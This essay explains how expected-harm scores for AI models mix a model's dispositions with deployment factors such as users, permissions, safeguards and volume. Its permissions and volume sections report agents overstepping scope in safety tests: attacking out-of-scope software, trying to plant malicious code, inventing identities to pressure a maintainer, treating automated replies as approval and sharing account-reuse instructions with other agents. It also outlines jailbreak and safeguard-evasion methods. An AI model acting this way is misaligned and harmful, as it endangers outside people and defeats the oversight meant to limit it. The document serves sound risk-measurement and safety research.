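# Separating an AI model's dispositions from its deployment exposure in expected-harm scores

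## What an expected-harm score measures

An expected-harm score estimates how much damage an AI system does, or would do, over a given amount of use. To compute it, an analyst multiplies the likelihood of each harm by its severity in each situation the system encounters, then adds up the products. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have long set safety limits in terms of likelihood and severity, and AI risk researchers have adopted this approach. But the score describes a system in use, including its users and safeguards, while a reader may want to know only how the model inside that system tends to behave.

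A language model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. The same weights can run in a homework helper or in an agent, which is a model that acts through software tools over many steps. The model's capability is what it is able to do. Its disposition, which much of the technical literature calls "propensity", is how it tends to behave in given contexts. The two can easily differ, since a model may be able to write working malware and still decline nearly every request for it. Exposure is everything about the setting that affects harm, including who uses the model, how much people use it, what it is allowed to access and what safeguards surround it. Severity is how bad a harm is once it happens, in whatever unit the analyst picks, such as dollars, deaths or points on a scale.

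### The formula

A context, written c, is one situation the model responds to: the request, the conversation so far, the instructions and the available tools. For a model m in a deployment D, the expected harm is

H(m, D) = V × Σ_c q(c) × f(m, c) × (1 − b(c)) × S(c)

where Σ_c means "add up over all contexts".

| Symbol | Meaning | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| V | Volume: how many contexts (say, conversations) the system handles in the period | How many people use the system, and how often |
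| q(c) | Context mix: the share of those that are of kind c | Who the users are and what the product is for |
| f(m, c) | Failure rate: the chance that the model does the harmful thing in context c | The model's disposition, within the limits of its capability |
| b(c) | The chance that safeguards stop the harm after the model has failed | Filters, monitoring, human checks |
| S(c) | Severity of the harm if it gets through | What is at stake, and what the system can reach |

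The letter m appears in only one factor on the right-hand side. Everything else belongs to the deployment.

Permissions, meaning the tools and data that a deployment makes available to the model, have no separate symbol. They affect the contexts, since a conversation in which the model can delete files is a different context from one in which it can only talk, and they also affect severity. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), which adapts the arithmetic of bank credit risk to AI agents, gives them a separate factor. It approximates expected harm as the probability of a harmful action multiplied by severity and by a "blast radius", the records, accounts or dollars that the action can reach. It calculates that probability as 1 − (1 − h)^T for a task of T steps, where h is the hazard at each step. If h is 1 in 1,000, an agent that takes ten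 steps has about a 1% chance of at least one harmful action, and an agent that takes a thousand steps has a 63% chance. So task length, which is a feature of the setting, changes a probability that at first looks like a property of the model.

### One model in two products

Suppose a model makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 1,000 medical questions and no dangerous errors on anything else. If we ignore safeguards (b = 0) and count each failure as one unit of harm (S = 1), H is the number of failures.

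One company builds a coding assistant on this model. Out of a million conversations, 0.1% are medical, so the expected number of dangerous errors is 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 1. Another company builds a health app on the same model. There, 90% of a million conversations are medical, so the expected number is 1,000,000 × 0.9 × 0.001 = 900.

The weights are identical, and so is f in every context, so the 900-fold gap comes entirely from q. If a worse model, which errs in 2 of every 1,000 medical questions, is deployed in the coding assistant, it causes 2 failures per million conversations. Someone comparing the incident logs of the coding assistant and the health app would conclude that this model is 450 times safer than the original, although it errs twice as often on medical questions. The remaining factors also change the total. If the health app adds a check that catches two-thirds of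 the errors, the total falls from 900 to 300, and if the app then triples its users, the total returns to 900.

### Putting numbers on severity

The example counted all failures equally, as do most tests of model safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard test sets for models) and found that 79% relied mainly or solely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for the levels.

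Researchers who grade severity need something to anchor the grades to. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) uses four reference outcomes: an extra ten-minute wait for a non-urgent online service, the loss of a month's income, a life-threatening injury, and a hundred deaths. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical advice, instead weights mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24. With those weights, 38 severe errors in the health app would outweigh 900 mild ones. *First, do NOHARM* chose its weights by searching for values that kept the ranking of models stable. That is a sensible aim for a leaderboard, but it doesn't show that a severe error does 24 times the damage of a mild one.

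A single grade can also combine two factors of the formula. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper on training models to give safe partial answers instead of refusing outright, grades responses on a four-level scale that combines the severity of the content with the likelihood of real-world harm. A response with a moderate worst case and a low likelihood of harm gets the grade "Low". This works well enough for comparing two answers, but an analyst who multiplied the grade by a separate estimate of likelihood would count likelihood twice.

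### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. In *AI-Related Risk*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) argue that this definition is too little help to anyone trying to reduce a risk. They bring in three components that researchers use to analyze the risk of natural disasters. The hazard is the source of potential harm, together with its magnitude and often its probability. Exposure is the people or things that could be harmed. Vulnerability is how susceptible those people or things are.

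Nobody can prevent a volcanic eruption, which is the hazard, but a government can reduce exposure by refusing building permits near the crater and reduce vulnerability by preparing shelters and evacuation plans. AI systems differ in which of these three components matters most. For software that looks for skin cancer, the main concern is the hazard, since a missed diagnosis can kill. A system that recommends videos or products does little harm to any one person, but it reaches nearly everybody online, so its risk comes mostly from exposure. Social robots for older adults or autistic children work in small, controlled settings, and their mistakes are mostly social blunders, so the main concern is the users' vulnerability.

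"Exposure" in this scheme is narrower than the sense defined above, which also includes permissions and safeguards. Roughly, the hazard corresponds to f and to what is at stake in S, and the disaster researchers' exposure corresponds to V and q. Vulnerability corresponds partly to who is asking, partly to how badly the same bad answer harms that person, and partly to b, because Zanotti and colleagues count spam filters and antivirus software as reducing users' vulnerability. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) applies the idea to individuals and rates the likelihood of harm separately for each user, alongside severity. The components also behave like factors in a product. Zanotti and colleagues hold that no risk exists unless all three are present, just as H is zero in the formula if V, f or S is zero.

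### Forecasting damage

An expected-harm score used to decide whether to release a model should include exposure, because the decision depends on what will happen after release. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) examine how such estimates could guide companies and regulators. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that an organisation will accept. For example, a threshold might forbid releasing a model if doing so would add more than a set number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. AI companies have tended to use capability thresholds instead, which trigger extra safety measures once a model can do something dangerous. Koessler and colleagues regard capability as an imperfect proxy for risk, because harm also depends on how many malicious actors there are, how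 able and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. But they also think that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to settle decisions alone, because there are so few past incidents to draw on. They would use risk thresholds to inform decisions, mainly by helping to set capability thresholds.

They also note that a threshold may be a single expected value or a set of paired likelihoods and severities, and that regulators concerned with deaths more often choose the pairs. This is understandable, since one death every year and a thousand deaths once in a thousand years have the same expected value, but few people would treat them as the same risk.

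*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure for estimating expected harm. It multiplies the frequency of triggering events by the probability that the full sequence leading to harm occurs, and then by the size of the harm. For deliberate misuse, the frequency is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each makes in a year. To illustrate with invented figures, 50 criminal groups that each make 20 attempts a year make 1,000 attempts in total. If an attack needs three steps and each succeeds half the time, 125 attacks succeed. At $200,000 in damage per successful attack, the expected harm is $25 million a year.

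The analyst first calculates this sum for a world in which the attackers have little or no AI help. Experts then estimate how each number would change if the attackers had a model able to solve a given benchmark task, and the difference between the two totals is the expected harm the model adds. A simulation combines the experts' ranges into a claim of the form "an X% chance of more than $Y in annual damage", which a decision-maker can compare with a threshold. Murray and colleagues call capabilities "only the source of risk", and accordingly most of their calculation concerns attackers, targets and defences. They ask experts to assume that a criminal group has full access to the model, so the estimates reflect the model's capability and don't account for how often it would refuse to help.

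In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) build on both works to compare AI companies' thresholds for cyber attacks and biological weapons. They describe release conditions as "constitutive rather than incidental" to the risk. These conditions are whether a developer offers a model as open weights, to the public, to vetted users or only to its own staff. The same model could be unacceptable as a free download but tolerable if used only inside the company that built it. They use their own priors as illustrative parameter values, so the structure of their argument deserves more trust than the numbers.

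A rough calculation by Yu and colleagues shows most clearly how small a part the model plays in a forecast. It estimates what copyright failures might cost a medium-sized platform running GPT-4 Turbo. On a benchmark of jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's refusals), the model reproduced protected material 0.6% of the time. Multiplying that rate by a 1% share of relevant hostile queries, 3.6 million queries a year, a 0.2% chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit, and average damages of $31,591 gives about $14,000 a year. Only the 0.6% describes the model. At the same rate, a platform with a million daily users would face a bill some hundreds of times larger.

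### Ranking models by how aligned they are

The same arithmetic can be used to rank models by alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people want of them. People disagree about what role exposure should play in such a ranking, and another example from Yu and colleagues shows why. They tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental-health scenarios. In scenarios about suicide attempts, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 each fell below the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time. Yu and colleagues then weighted the results by estimated platform share, which was 59% for gpt-5.6-sol and 3% for claude-sonnet-5, and put the potential-harm burden of gpt-5.6-sol at about 14 times that of claude-sonnet-5.

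That total is the right figure for a health official deciding where better answers would help the most teenagers. As a comparison of the two models, though, it is close to a ranking of market share, and it may even put them in the wrong order. By the same estimates, gpt-5.6-sol has about 20 times as many of these interactions each month, so its burden per interaction is roughly a third lower than the other model's. The inputs are too rough to rely much on that difference, but the reversal shows that multiplying by volume can change which model looks worse.

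The argument for leaving exposure out is that a model does not become less aligned when it gains customers. If exposure counts, a developer who fixes half of its model's failures while tripling its users gets a worse score. But developers choose their release conditions and safeguards, and it seems odd to give them no credit for choosing well. Yu and colleagues hold that safety "emerges from interactions between systems, users, and contexts". If so, a score that leaves out the setting is a poor measure of safety. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), a study of AI agents in small and medium-sized firms, found that the choice of model mattered far less than how a firm configured the agent. If that holds more widely, a ranking that leaves out the setting gives buyers information about only the smaller of the two influences.

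A score can also leave out exposure without anyone arguing for it. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a paper mainly about whether cheap models will catch up with expensive ones, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) suggest measuring expected harm as H(t, ε) = ε r^t. Here ε is the share of benchmark tasks on which the model misbehaves, t is time, and r is the factor by which the harm per instance grows in each unit of time. The formula has no term for exposure. It is meant to reflect that the rate of misbehaviour on a fixed benchmark can never exceed 100%, while the harm from each instance may keep growing as models become more capable. If ε halves every year while the harm per instance triples, expected harm rises by half each year even as the benchmark result improves.

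Fogelson and colleagues present this as a hypothetical and do not measure r. Their expression has no term for volume, context mix or safeguards, but r still depends on an unstated assumption about permissions, because a more capable model does greater damage only where somebody has given it access to something where greater damage is possible. The expression also makes severity depend on the model, so S(c) in the formula above would have to become S(m, c).

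Two of the exposure terms are fairly easy to remove from a ranking. Dividing by the amount of use removes V, and testing the model with its safeguards switched off removes b. The context mix is harder to remove because f varies by context, so any single figure for a model has to be a weighted average of those values. The model in the medical example fails once in a million conversations on the coding assistant's mix and nine times in ten thousand on the health app's mix. Nothing in the model's parameters makes either figure the true one.

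## How users, permissions, safeguards and volume change one model's score

The coding assistant and the health app differed only in what people asked. Products built on one model also differ in who uses them, what the model can access, what safeguards might stop a bad output from doing damage, and how heavily people use them. Researchers have measured some of these effects with the model's weights held fixed, but for the others they have mostly developed ways to calculate them.

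### Users

Users determine the context mix, q(c), as they did in the health app. They also affect severity, S(c), because advice such as fasting for a day is fine for most adults but dangerous for some people with diabetes.

*Safe for Whom?* measured how severity depends on the user by grading the same answers for different people. The researchers used language models to turn 2,700 Reddit posts about health and personal finance into general questions, on themes such as managing debt or buying a home, and put these to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Separately, paid professionals with postgraduate degrees and experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as a low income, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to.

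OpenAI's o3 model then graded each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), considering the likelihood and severity of harm and whether the answer included adequate precautions. It graded each answer twice, once for a generic user and once for a client whose profile it was given. The answer was the same both times, so the behaviour of the model that wrote it can't explain any difference between the grades.

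In a further experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the client to the question itself, since real users often say something about themselves. These are the approximate grades from both experiments:

| Client's vulnerability | Generic user | Grader sees the profile | Grader sees the profile and the question includes some facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5–6 | 5–6 |
| Medium | 5 | 4 for health, 5 for finance | 4–5 |
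| High | 5 | 3 | almost 4 |

For the most vulnerable clients, an answer that looked "safe" was in fact "somewhat unsafe". For the least vulnerable, the generic grade was about right or slightly too harsh. If an analyst counts any grade below 4 as a failure, the typical answer passes for some clients and fails for others. The failure rate f then seems to rise when a product gains vulnerable users, even if the model gives everybody the same answers.

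Adding facts to the question, by contrast, changes the context c, so the model can give a different and better answer. This raised the grades for highly vulnerable clients by somewhat less than a point but left them about a point below the generic grade. The results did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals ranked as most relevant and the ones that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention. The two rankings were very similar, sharing an average of 4.5 of the top five facts for health and 3.75 for finance. At least on this evidence, people are willing to disclose roughly the right facts, but the answers still don't adapt enough.

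The researchers did not check o3's grades against human experts, and a grader that reads about a client's illness and debts might mark down almost any advice, however sensible. The client profiles were few and not representative of real users, and the test covered single questions rather than long conversations. The effect went in the same direction for all three models and both subjects, and the researchers put more weight on its direction than on its size. A grade on the seven-point scale doesn't measure an amount of damage, so an analyst can't get a value for S(c) from a fall from 5 to 3.

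### Permissions

Permissions change both the contexts a model encounters and the severity, S(c), of what it does in them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, learned this from an accident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which seven models attacked simulated networks. AISI gave the models live internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous activity.

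In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the out-of-bounds actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages don't support strong conclusions, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity.

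We also can't tell from the incident how much difference internet access made, because AISI describes no matching runs of the exercise with the connection off. Disconnecting the agents would have removed this risk to outsiders, since an agent without a connection could not have contacted a real maintainer. But these runs don't show whether the agent would still have been disposed to try something similar inside the simulation.

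Other features of the setting may also have contributed. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but did not specify how they could use the internet.

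In September 2026 AISI published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, again with cyber classifiers off. The tests were simulations, so no real systems were at risk. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still completed such attacks occasionally.

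Instructions and technical barriers affect different parts of the formula. Narrowing the scope in the prompt changes the context, so the attack rates under the original and rewritten instructions are two values of f for the same weights. Disconnecting the machine doesn't restrict what the agent can attempt, but it limits the damage an attempt can do, which lowers S. A company that disconnects the machine therefore relies much less on the model's disposition than one that counts on the model to follow the instruction.

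Approval steps can also fail as safeguards. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. According to Help Net Security, it sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The older models never asked. An analyst who recorded only that "the agent must ask first" would have missed that no person was reviewing the requests.

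AISI regards the model's possible awareness of being in a simulation as the main limitation of these results. The results also cover only one kind of task. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, reports a different simulation, with 54,218 tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for relatively serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. GPT-6 Astra therefore looks about twice as good as GPT-5.6 Sol in Socket's simulation, but more than four times worse in AISI's.

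Access can raise measured capability as well as measured misbehaviour. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes a later AISI exercise without internet access. GPT-6 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 11 runs it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. But a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. AISI plans to test a future version from starting positions both outside and inside the network, which would provide the matched comparison that the July runs lacked.

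In all these examples, the tester sets the model's permissions. In ordinary use, an operator may widen a model's permissions because it has behaved well, and exposure then depends partly on disposition.

### Safeguards

The term b(c) is the chance that safeguards stop a harm after the model has failed. AISI's figures come from tests with one major safeguard switched off, so they don't show what a member of the public could get the same models to do.

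In September 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with different safeguards. If the weights are identical, f is the same for both in every context, and any difference in expected harm must come from the safeguards or other parts of the setting. An evaluator with access to both could send them the same requests and attribute any difference in harmful outputs to the safeguards. Comparing incident reports would be less useful, since the two products may have different users.

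An analyst needs more than the share of requests a safeguard blocks to estimate annual harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for turning that share into a harm estimate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The paper's example concerns novices who want to cause large-scale harm with the help of an AI assistant, and it treats safeguards as delays. An attacker who has to spend weeks getting round the filters may give up before succeeding.

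The method begins with the developer paying a group of people, called a red team, to try to get around the safeguards and obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer records how many answers each person gets and how long it takes. Account bans would keep interrupting this work, so the developer tells the red team when a ban would have occurred and adds a time penalty. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, which determines the penalty.

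The developer then calculates the annual risk:

R = A × L × ∫ p(t) w(t) dt

Here A is the number of attempts a year and L is the average damage from a successful one. w(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it. The integral is the average chance of success over all attackers.

Experts estimate p(t) for a world without the assistant and for a world in which the assistant answers every request. The results from the red team give p(t) for the assistant with safeguards:

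p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

In this equation, r is a number of requests, Q is how many requests an attacker would make per day without obstacles, and E(r) is the extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards. According to the equation, safeguards delay an attacker's progress but don't otherwise change it. If 200 requests would take 20 days without safeguards, and getting them past the safeguards takes another 40, the attacker's chance of success after 60 days is the same as it would have been after 20 days without safeguards.

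This example uses invented numbers to show the effect on the total. There are 100 attempts a year, and each success causes $10 million in damage. Half of the attackers give up after 60 days and half after 180. The safeguards triple the time each attempt takes.

| Scenario | Chance of success in 60 days | Chance of success in 180 days | Expected successes a year | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
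| No assistant | 1% | 3% | 2 | $20 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 5% | 15% | 10 | $100 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 2% | 5% | 3.5 | $35 million |

Clymer and colleagues define "uplift" as the risk with the assistant minus the risk without it. In the example, safeguards reduce uplift from $80 million a year to $15 million. If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, which gets any request past the safeguards, E(r) falls to nearly zero and annual damage rises back towards $100 million.

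Risk doesn't rise immediately when a jailbreak appears, because attacks take time. In a simulation with example parameters, Clymer and colleagues found that risk exceeded the acceptable level three months after the jailbreak appeared. A developer who could fix the problem or restrict access within a month would be in time, but would be too late to stop an attack that takes only a few days.

A single value of b also leaves out how long safeguards delay an attacker. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests. If blocked users can try again freely and each try is independent, an attacker needs 100 tries on average, and an automated script could make those quickly. If the developer bans accounts after a few suspicious requests and makes new ones hard to obtain, the same 100 tries might take months. The value of b per request is the same in both cases, but the annual harm is very different.

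Clymer and colleagues describe their risk model as a toy model with very uncertain parameters. They acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, and they recommend choosing inputs that err on the side of overestimating risk. One assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed, although a capable new assistant might attract people who would never have tried without it. Restricting access to vetted users should also reduce the number of attackers who can use the assistant. Another assumption is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attack takes.

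This method is also hard to use for comparing safeguards on a single set of weights, because Clymer and colleagues count refusal training, which changes the weights, as a safeguard. Their unprotected assistant is a version trained to answer every request. Part of the gap between the protected and unprotected assistants may therefore be a difference between two models, and how to classify it depends on whether refusal training counts as part of the model.

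### Volume

Volume, V, looks like the easiest part of exposure to deal with, because it multiplies everything else. If a model does something harmful with probability p each time someone uses it, the expected number of harmful events in n uses is n × p. The chance of at least one event behaves differently. If the uses are independent, it is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same calculation as for the steps of an agent's task. For a failure that happens once in 10 million uses, the two compare as follows:

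| Uses | Expected events | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | 100 | almost 100% |

While harmful events are unlikely, the chance of at least one is nearly the same as the expected number. As volume grows, the chance levels off but the expected number keeps growing. An expected-harm score uses the expected number, which suits harms that recur. For a catastrophe that could happen only once, the chance of it happening at all is more useful.

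The formula for the chance of at least one event holds only if uses are independent, and they may not be. In AISI's July runs, one agent publicly posted offers to collaborate with other agents and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. Jailbreaks spread similarly among human users. In both cases one failure makes others more likely, so p measured in isolated tests will be too low for the deployment.

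The first row of the table also implies that a developer who tests this model on 1,000 queries has a 99.99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for forecasting failures that are too rare to appear in a test. Models choose their words partly at random, so a query that almost always gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the behaviour its "elicitation probability". Even if no query in a test produces a harmful answer, some will have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the method uses these differences to make its forecast.

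The forecast estimates how the worst query's elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. Suppose that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, or 10^−6, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000, or 10^−4. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to keep shrinking by about the same proportion with each tenfold increase in queries. The next two values would be about 2.7 and 1.8, so the forecast is about 1 in 460 for the worst query in 10,000 and about 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000. An attacker who repeated that last query would need about 60 attempts on average to elicit the behavior.

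Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line, log(1/n) = αψ + β, where ψ is now the score that only one query in n exceeds. They estimate α and β from the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to make forecasts for larger n. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, which shows that the upper tails of many distributions come to resemble one of a few standard shapes. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces the straight line.

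To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the worst results among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they could lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready.

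Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of n queries produces the harmful sentence when each query is used once. The simple formula above gives every use the same p, but here each query has its own, so the chance is one minus the product of all the (1 − p) terms. With many queries, this chance can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. Forecasts from 1,000 queries were typically wrong by a factor of about 20, which is large for a damage estimate but smaller than the simpler method's typical factor of about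 300.

Jones and colleagues also applied the method to products instead of attackers. Developers adapt a model to a product with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user usually doesn't see. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants with various personalities in fields such as sales and medicine. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They forecast how likely the model was to choose such an option under the worst system prompt, and were off by 5 percentage points on average. Such forecasts are useful to a developer whose model will be used in thousands of products that the developer never sees, although an answer to a multiple-choice question may not predict what an agent would do.

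All these forecasts change only V. They assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so q(c) stays the same. But real attackers adapt to the model, and users find new uses for it. The longest forecasts also covered only a thousandfold increase in queries, while the increase from a safety test to a popular product can be a millionfold.

### Keeping the numbers apart

Conversations with people in mental-health distress show why it helps to report the parts of a total separately. A hypothetical chatbot has 10 million weekly users, and 1 in 1,000 of them talks to it about suicidal thoughts in a given week. Both figures are invented. The example also uses the 12.5% failure rate that Yu and colleagues found for gpt-5.6-sol in their scenarios about suicide attempts. If each of these people has one such conversation, the expected number of poor responses is 10,000,000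 × 0.001 × 0.125 = 1,250 a week.

Now suppose the total doubles to 2,500. The chatbot may have twice as many users, or the same number of users who are twice as likely to be in distress, perhaps because it has become popular with a more troubled group. Or the model may have become twice as likely to respond badly. Only the last is a change in the model, and we can't tell from the total alone whether that is what happened.

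The share of people in distress is a share of users, while the failure rate applies to conversations, so the calculation also needs the number of conversations per user. If each distressed user has four conversations a week, the expected number of poor responses is 5,000. How many people receive at least one depends on how the failures are spread. If they are independent, the chance for each person is 1 − 0.875^4, or 41%, and about 4,100 people are affected. If the model instead fails the same people every time because of something in how they write, only 1,250 are affected, but each receives four poor responses.

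The share of people in distress is probably the hardest of the three numbers to measure, because a developer has to find a rare group among millions of conversations. Suppose an automated detector catches all 10,000 people in distress and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. It would flag about 110,000 people, and a developer who took that as the number in distress would overstate the weekly harm elevenfold, even if they had measured the model's behavior correctly.

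## What counts as the model's own disposition

Once an analyst takes users, permissions, safeguards and volume out of an expected-harm score, what remains should describe the model. This remainder is f(m, c), the rate at which model m fails in context c. It has a value for every possible context, including many more in which the model has never been used than in which it has. Similarly, a glass can be fragile for a century without breaking, so its fragility must concern what would happen if it were struck. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about how to define such properties exactly and how much an object's surroundings matter.

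### Fragile glasses and live wires

The simple conditional analysis holds that a thing is disposed to give a certain response to a stimulus if and only if it would give that response if it received the stimulus. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck, and a chatbot is disposed to supply malware if it would do so when asked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists Ryle, Goodman and Quine among the philosophers who endorsed the analysis.

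C. B. Martin challenged the conditional analysis of dispositions with an imaginary machine, the electro-fink. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin's machine is attached to a dead wire and makes it live the instant something touches it. Because the wire would conduct if touched, the analysis wrongly counts it as live. The machine can also run in reverse, cutting off a live wire at the moment of contact, and the analysis then wrongly counts that wire as dead. A disposition that would vanish when triggered is "finkish". David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), points out that such cases needn't be exotic, since a fast circuit breaker does much the same thing.

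A mask leaves the disposition in place and blocks its effect. For example, careful packing can keep a glass from breaking when struck, though the glass is still fragile. A mimicker produces the effect without the disposition. In an example of Lewis's, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up broken if struck, but few people would call it fragile.

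Lewis repairs the analysis by appealing to intrinsic properties, which a thing has regardless of its surroundings, such as the molecular structure of a glass. On his version, a thing is disposed to give a response if it has an intrinsic property that would combine with the stimulus to cause the response, if the thing kept that property for long enough after the stimulus. The condition about keeping the property deals with finks but not with masks, as Schlosser notes in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, because the packed glass keeps its structure and still survives the blow. Schlosser proposes a further amendment to cover masks.

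This repair rests on a principle that matters more for AI than the repair's exact wording. Lewis holds that exact duplicates, under the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions. He imagines a sorcerer who will make one glass from a production line unbreakable the moment anything strikes it, but who has not yet changed it. The other glasses are fragile and this one is exactly like them, so it is fragile too, and the disposition that protects it belongs to the sorcerer. Copies of a model's weights are duplicates in this sense. If two companies run the same file, the principle implies that any difference in how often their products do harm comes from something outside the file.

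### Is an output filter a mask?

Suppose a filter reads a model's answers and deletes any that contain malware. Whether it masks the model's disposition, as packing material masks a glass's fragility, depends on which response we mean. The filter masks the disposition if the response is "the user receives malware", but not if it is "the model writes malware", because the model has already written it when the filter acts. The formula uses the second description, so it counts the failure in f and the blocking in b.

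A filter that stops a request before it reaches the model is more like keeping the hammer away from the glass, because it changes the mix of contexts the model receives. If a product instead hands the conversation to a more cautious model as soon as a request looks suspicious, it is closer to a fink, which removes a disposition when its trigger appears. An outsider who tested only the product would find no sign of the original model's tendency, but every other copy of the weights would still have it.

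When a model's weights are released openly, the model can gain a disposition because someone tries to trigger it. Suppose a model refuses every request for malware. An attacker can download it, retrain it until it stops refusing, and then ask for malware. The developer correctly measured the refusal rate of the model it released, but the attacker is using a different model.

Lewis suspects that talk of masks is only a style of "book-keeping". We can say that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck and that the packing masks this, or that the glass is disposed to break only when struck without packing. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen choose the second description and extend it to finks, which lets them keep the simple analysis. But Lewis can't treat the choice as free, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. If the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck and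 its unpacked duplicate is, then duplicates can differ in their dispositions, which Lewis denies.

The two styles predict the same incidents for a single product, but only one still works when somebody moves the model to another product. If an analyst has recorded that the model gives out malware in 5% of cases and that the filter catches 90% of those, they can predict what will happen in a product with no filter. They can't do this if they have recorded only the combined rate of 0.5%.

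### How strong a disposition is

Under the conditional analyses, a thing either has a disposition or lacks it, but comparing models requires degrees. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman allow for degrees in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008). On their view, a thing is disposed to give a response in condition C if it would do so in some suitable proportion of C-cases. A C-case is a specific way C could come about, such as a drop from exactly one metre onto a surface of a certain hardness. One glass is more fragile than another if it would break in a larger proportion of these cases.

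They support this with the example of a concrete block that has an Achilles' heel. The block withstands heavy forces, but a chain reaction breaks it if it lands on one particular corner at just the right angle and with just the right force. The block isn't fragile, because it survives in nearly every case. Likewise, a crystal glass is still fragile even if it would survive one peculiar fall.

A model that refuses all harmful requests except those that begin with one odd string resembles a concrete block that breaks only when dropped on a weak corner. By Manley and Wasserman's standard, the model is barely disposed to help with harm. But people who drop concrete blocks don't usually aim for the weak corner, while attackers search for the string and share it. The disposition can therefore be weak while the expected harm is high, because expected harm also depends on the mix of contexts the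 model meets in deployment.

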